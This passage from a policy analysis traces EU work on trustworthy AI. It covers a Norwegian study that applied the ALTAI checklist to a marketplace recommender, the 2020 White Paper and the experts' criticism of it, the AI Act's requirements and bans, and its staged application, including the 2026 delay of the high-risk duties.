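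Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, provided the missing comparison between assessors in September 2026, in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*. They studied a Norwegian platform where people buy and sell used goods. The platform recommends products using an AI component that the company bought ready-made. The component draws on users' browsing, earlier purchases and demographic characteristics.

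The researchers, who work in human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, first tried the section on human agency and oversight separately, then discussed where they had read the questions differently. Each then completed the whole assessment alone. Two senior employees of the company, one in management and one in a technical role, completed a fourth assessment together.

The four results differed widely. On transparency, one researcher gave the component 0, the other two gave it about 3, and the company gave it about 4, so the scores covered the entire scale. The assessors agreed most closely on technical robustness and safety, which they all rated low. Tokas and colleagues conclude that agreement between assessors was low, and that users should treat the radar diagram as a starting point for discussion rather than a measurement. A certificate based on such scores would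 have depended heavily on who filled in the form.

The company gave itself about 4 for privacy and for transparency but only 1 to 1.5 on the other five requirements. On most of those five, it scored itself lower than one of the outside researchers did. Its high mark for transparency is odd, because its senior staff could not answer several questions about how the component works. The technical lead explained that the company had developed no model of its own and had "bought standard off-the-shelf products".

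The researchers disagreed partly because they lacked documentation. They had no full description of the model or its training data, and no results from tests of its performance, fairness or security. The tool has no "don't know" option, so they had to guess. A recommender that uses demographic characteristics may discriminate, but without those records they could judge only its visible behaviour and the company's controls. They would probably still have disagreed on some points with complete records, since fairness and social impact are partly matters of value.

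Tokas and colleagues cannot say how much each cause contributed. They examined only one component, and they did not ask the supplier for its documents because they wanted to test ALTAI under the conditions buyers usually face. Developers assessing their own systems might well agree more.

The researchers found the exercise useful for raising concerns they might otherwise have missed, but the company found it "very little useful" for evaluating the component and thought the questions were aimed at firms that develop their own algorithms. Some of the advice also suited the case badly. For example, a stop button has no obvious use on a shopping website.

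*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom whose employers use AI in their core business. Ten said they had to take other firms' compliance on "blind faith", and eight complained of a lack of tools for assessing AI, about five years after ALTAI appeared. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own contacts, but the complaint about suppliers fits the Norwegian case.

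It fits the recruitment example too. A company that buys its ranking system can train the recruiter and have her read more applications. But without the developer's records, it cannot say what data the system learned from or whether the developer tested it for bias against women. Tokas and colleagues recommend letting users state how certain they are, adapting the questions to the user's role, and involving the supplier. Whoever maintains the assessment tool could make the first two changes, but the third requires the supplier's consent, which a buyer cannot compel with a voluntary checklist.

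## From voluntary requirements to binding law, 2019 to 2026

In July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for president of the European Commission, promised in her *Political Guidelines* to "put forward legislation for a coordinated European approach" to the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. The pilot of the assessment list was only weeks old and had no results yet, so it cannot have been her reason for wanting a law.

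Von der Leyen took office on 1 December 2019. On 19 February 2020, within her first 100 days in office, the Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which set out policy options and invited comments but was not legislation. The paper's account of her promise includes the phrase "a coordinated European approach" but omits the word "legislation". The Commission did not publish the draft law until April 2021.

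In the white paper, the Commission "strongly supports a human-centric approach based on" the communication. It lists the seven requirements and argues that a clear regulatory framework, on top of the non-binding guidelines, would build trust. It also concludes that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed", a conclusion it had not reached in 2019.

### Could the pilot reveal a gap in the law?

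According to the Commission, a "key result" of the feedback from the pilot was that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements but did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight in many economic sectors.

A checklist test is weak evidence for such a claim. Participants could report which questions repeated duties they already had, and that would help a lawyer decide where to look. But the lawyer would still have to read the law to find out whether it requires human oversight in, say, insurance, because a participant who reports no such duty may not know of it. Outsiders also cannot check the phrase "many economic sectors" without a published breakdown of the participants by sector.

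The conclusion was probably still right. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts purely automated decisions, so it may not help a job applicant if a recruiter approves the computer's ranking. In the white paper, the European Commission also reviewed existing law and found other gaps. General product safety law covered products but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. It also dealt mainly with risks present when a product reached the market, although updates and further learning can change an AI system afterwards. The review partly provided the mapping of existing law that BEUC, ANEC and Access Now had requested in 2019, and it supports the case for legislation better than the pilot does.

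### Which uses would count as high-risk

The communication had relied on each organisation's own judgement, but the Commission now proposed new legal duties for high-risk uses only. A use would be high-risk if it belonged to a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and if the particular use was itself likely to create significant risks. Software that diagnoses cancer would meet both conditions. A hospital's appointment system would meet only the first, because a fault in it would normally do too little harm to justify legislation.

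The Commission added exceptions for uses that would be high-risk in any sector. It named recruitment and other situations affecting workers' rights, as well as remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance in public places. The company that ranks job applicants would therefore have had to comply whatever its sector. It was less clear whether a bank's loan system would be covered. Refusing a loan can seriously affect a person, but the Commission did not include finance among its example sectors.

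Existing law would continue to apply to AI applications that were not classed as high-risk, and the Commission suggested a voluntary labelling scheme for them. Companies could choose whether to join, but the requirements would become binding once they used the label.

### Six types of requirement

The Commission proposed six types of requirement for high-risk systems:

- training data broad and representative enough to avoid danger and unlawful discrimination;
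- records of the data, programming and training methods;
- information about what the system can do, and notice to people that they are dealing with AI;
- robustness and accuracy;
- human oversight;
- specific rules for remote biometric identification.

Parts of the white paper come almost word for word from the communication. On robustness, the Commission asked in 2019 that systems withstand "both overt attacks and more subtle attempts to manipulate data or algorithms themselves". The white paper repeats this phrase, along with the demands that results be reproducible and that systems be accurate "or at least correctly reflect their level of accuracy". Its list omits the communication's requirement for a fall-back plan.

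The white paper repeats the communication's statement that human oversight "helps ensuring [sic] that an AI system does not undermine human autonomy". But it replaces the communication's three approaches (in the loop, on the loop, in command) with practical examples. Only a person might be allowed to reject a claim for social security benefits, while a system might reject a credit card application immediately if a person could review the decision afterwards. A driverless car might have a stop button, or its designers might make it stop when visibility is poor. These examples are more useful than the three labels because they show when a person would act.

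The white paper dropped societal and environmental well-being from the requirements. It repeated the communication's sentence about considering AI "from the perspective of society as a whole" in its introduction, where the sentence would create no duty.

### "Experts were ignored in the process"

Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna who was also in the expert group, responded in April 2020 with *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They thought the best proposal was to check high-risk systems before they reach the market. But they found the division into high and low risk too coarse, and warned that it could be a "Trojan horse" for unflagged systems that might do harm later or in an unexpected use. They saw no good reason to single out sectors, because applications move from one to another.

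They suspected that the Commission wanted to regulate health and mobility strictly while leaving the private sector alone. That suspicion was overstated, because the exception for recruitment would have covered every private employer. But their objection to sectors was sound, and the later Act has no separate sector condition.

The two also complained that the white paper contained no substantive ethics and left out the experts' proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics. The paper did not deal with autonomous weapons either. The Commission had excluded military uses in a single sentence that gave no reason.

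Their last complaint was about how the Commission had treated the group. It published the white paper without waiting for the experts' final results and without sending them a copy, so they learned of it from the press. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They were right about the timing, since the revised assessment list came out five months later. But the sentences carried over from the communication show that the experts' earlier work had some influence, although the experts had no say in which parts the Commission kept.

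### The 2021 proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In its impact assessment, it compared a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, binding rules for high-risk systems, the same rules combined with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems, and binding rules for all AI. It chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest. Binding rules for all AI were the only option that matched the scope of the seven requirements, but the Commission considered them too burdensome. It expected the high-risk rules to cover between 5 and 15 per cent of AI applications.

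The Commission cited the pilot again in the explanatory memorandum, where it wrote that its minimum requirements derived from the experts' guidelines, "piloted by more than 350 organisations", and that many diligent operators already met them. However, the organisations had tried out a list of questions and had not tested whether a company could meet the proposed legal duties, or at what cost.

The proposal replaced the two-part test with two annexes. One lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and toys, and the other lists uses of AI such as selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The proposal left environmental sustainability, accessibility, participation by affected people, and diversity in development teams to the voluntary codes.

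### Parliament's Article 4a

The European Parliament tried to put the requirements back into the law. Under Article 4a of the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, everyone covered by the Act would have had to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles when developing or using AI. The principles were the seven requirements minus accountability. Parliament also wanted high-risk systems to be able to record their energy consumption, which would have made part of environmental well-being binding.

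Article 4a would have been weaker than it looked, because high-risk systems would have satisfied it by meeting the Act's detailed requirements, and Parliament specified that the principles created no new obligations for other systems. Its main practical effect might have been on technical standards, since the Commission would have had to include the principles in its requests to the standards bodies.

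The final Act, dated 13 June 2024, lists all seven principles in recital 27, but a recital creates no duty by itself. The recital explains each principle except accountability and calls them "non-binding ethical principles", although the experts had called them requirements and used "principles" for four other items. It only encourages standards bodies to take them into account. In 2026 the EU inserted a new Article 4a, on a different subject from the earlier one. It lets organisations process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

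Two other recitals refer to the experts' work. According to recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 165 encourages providers and users of all AI systems to apply elements of "the Union's Ethics Guidelines" voluntarily, although the experts had said that the text was not an official Commission document. Under Article 95, the Commission's AI Office and the member states must encourage codes of conduct for this purpose. A company may write its own code or join one drawn up by an industry association. The subjects include the ethics guidelines, environmental sustainability, AI literacy, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people. The Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the codes work.

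### The seven requirements in the AI Act

The table below lists the main articles that make each requirement binding. Most apply only to high-risk systems, but Article 50 also covers other systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the latest changes in the text of the Act.

| Requirement of 2019 | Main binding articles | What stayed voluntary or outside the Act |
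|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (design for oversight); 26 (competent overseers) | Oversight of systems that are not high-risk |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management); 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Reproducible results |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 (quality of data) | Personal privacy, which data protection law covers |
| Transparency | 11 (documentation); 12 (logs); 13 (information for users); 50 (notice of AI and of artificial content) | Openness about the business reasons for using AI |
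| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (detecting and correcting bias); 16 (accessibility); 27 (fundamental rights assessment) | Diverse design teams; consulting affected people |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty; 53 (documenting the energy use of general-purpose models) | Almost everything, above all environmental well-being |
| Accountability | 17 (quality management, with defined responsibilities); 27 | Public audit reports; compensation, which liability law covers |

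The Act also addresses societal well-being by classifying systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. The Commission had asked for particular care with such systems in 2019. Article 27, which appears in two rows of the table, requires only public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain users in banking and insurance to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. An ordinary employer therefore does not have to make this assessment for its recruitment software.

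That employer would still benefit from legal duties on the developer, which a voluntary checklist could not impose. Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions that state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups and what data it was trained on. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the recruiter can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override it. The Norwegian marketplace that could not explain its recommendation component would benefit much less, because recommending used goods is not a high-risk use.

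The AI Act also keeps self-assessment. The developer of recruitment software checks its own compliance under Article 43 and then applies the CE mark, the EU's general sign of conformity. But authorities can now inspect its documents, and breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

### The red lines in law

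The AI Act partly bans one of the four uses that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out, and bans another under conditions. Article 5 prohibits scoring people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The ban applies to companies as well as public authorities. It is closer to the experts' qualified wording of December 2018 than to the blanket exclusion Metzinger wanted.

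Article 5 bans the police from using real-time face recognition to identify people remotely in public places, except to find certain victims and missing persons, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Identifying people from recorded footage is classed as high-risk rather than banned. The Act also bans the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases.

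Article 50 of the AI Act addresses disguised AI. It requires developers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious or the system is authorised for use against crime. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and recognising emotions at work or in education. The bans go further than the 2019 list on some subjects and less far on others.

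### Trustworthy or acceptably risky?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU has conflated the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. They review research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and conclude that the EU relies on too simple a notion of trust and overstates what its law can do. People might distrust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one, whatever its legal status.

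Article 9 shows the conflation most clearly. The developer must reduce risks until the remainder "is judged to be acceptable", and in most cases the developer makes that judgement first. The developer of a system that ranks applicants might accept a small risk that the system overlooks good ones. A rejected applicant bears that risk but had no part in accepting it, so the developer's judgement gives them little reason to trust the system.

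This counts against the Commission's claim that regulation will create trust, which goes back to the "win-win proposition" of 2019. It is not a strong objection to the duties themselves, since any safety law has to tolerate some risk. The experts had said that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The Act adds legal requirements and can make systems more robust, but it leaves much of the ethical component to recital 27 and voluntary codes.

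### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the original bans and the rules on AI literacy have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties of developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The transparency duties of Article 50 followed on 2 August 2026, when enforcement of all these rules also began. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, also published by the Commission, says that developers of the most advanced models must, among other duties, notify the Commission of these models and reduce their systemic risks.

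The Act's newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, prohibits AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). On the same day, a transition period ended for older systems that generate artificial content, so their developers must now also mark that content as artificial.

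The high-risk duties do not apply yet. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the digital omnibus on AI. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. They would have begun no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

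The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments on 26 March and, after reaching agreement with the Council, the final text on 16 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for the listed uses would have begun. It drops the link to standards and makes the latest possible dates fixed, which delays the duties by 16 months for the listed uses and a year for regulated products. The legislators said they did this because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

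Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 27 are therefore law but do not yet bind anyone. The European Union also weakened the AI literacy duty, so organisations must support their staff's learning but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. But it introduced fines for suppliers that fail to agree in writing to give the developer of a high-risk system the information it needs.

Some high-risk systems will remain exempt after the duties take effect. A developer that puts a ranking system on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting the duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.
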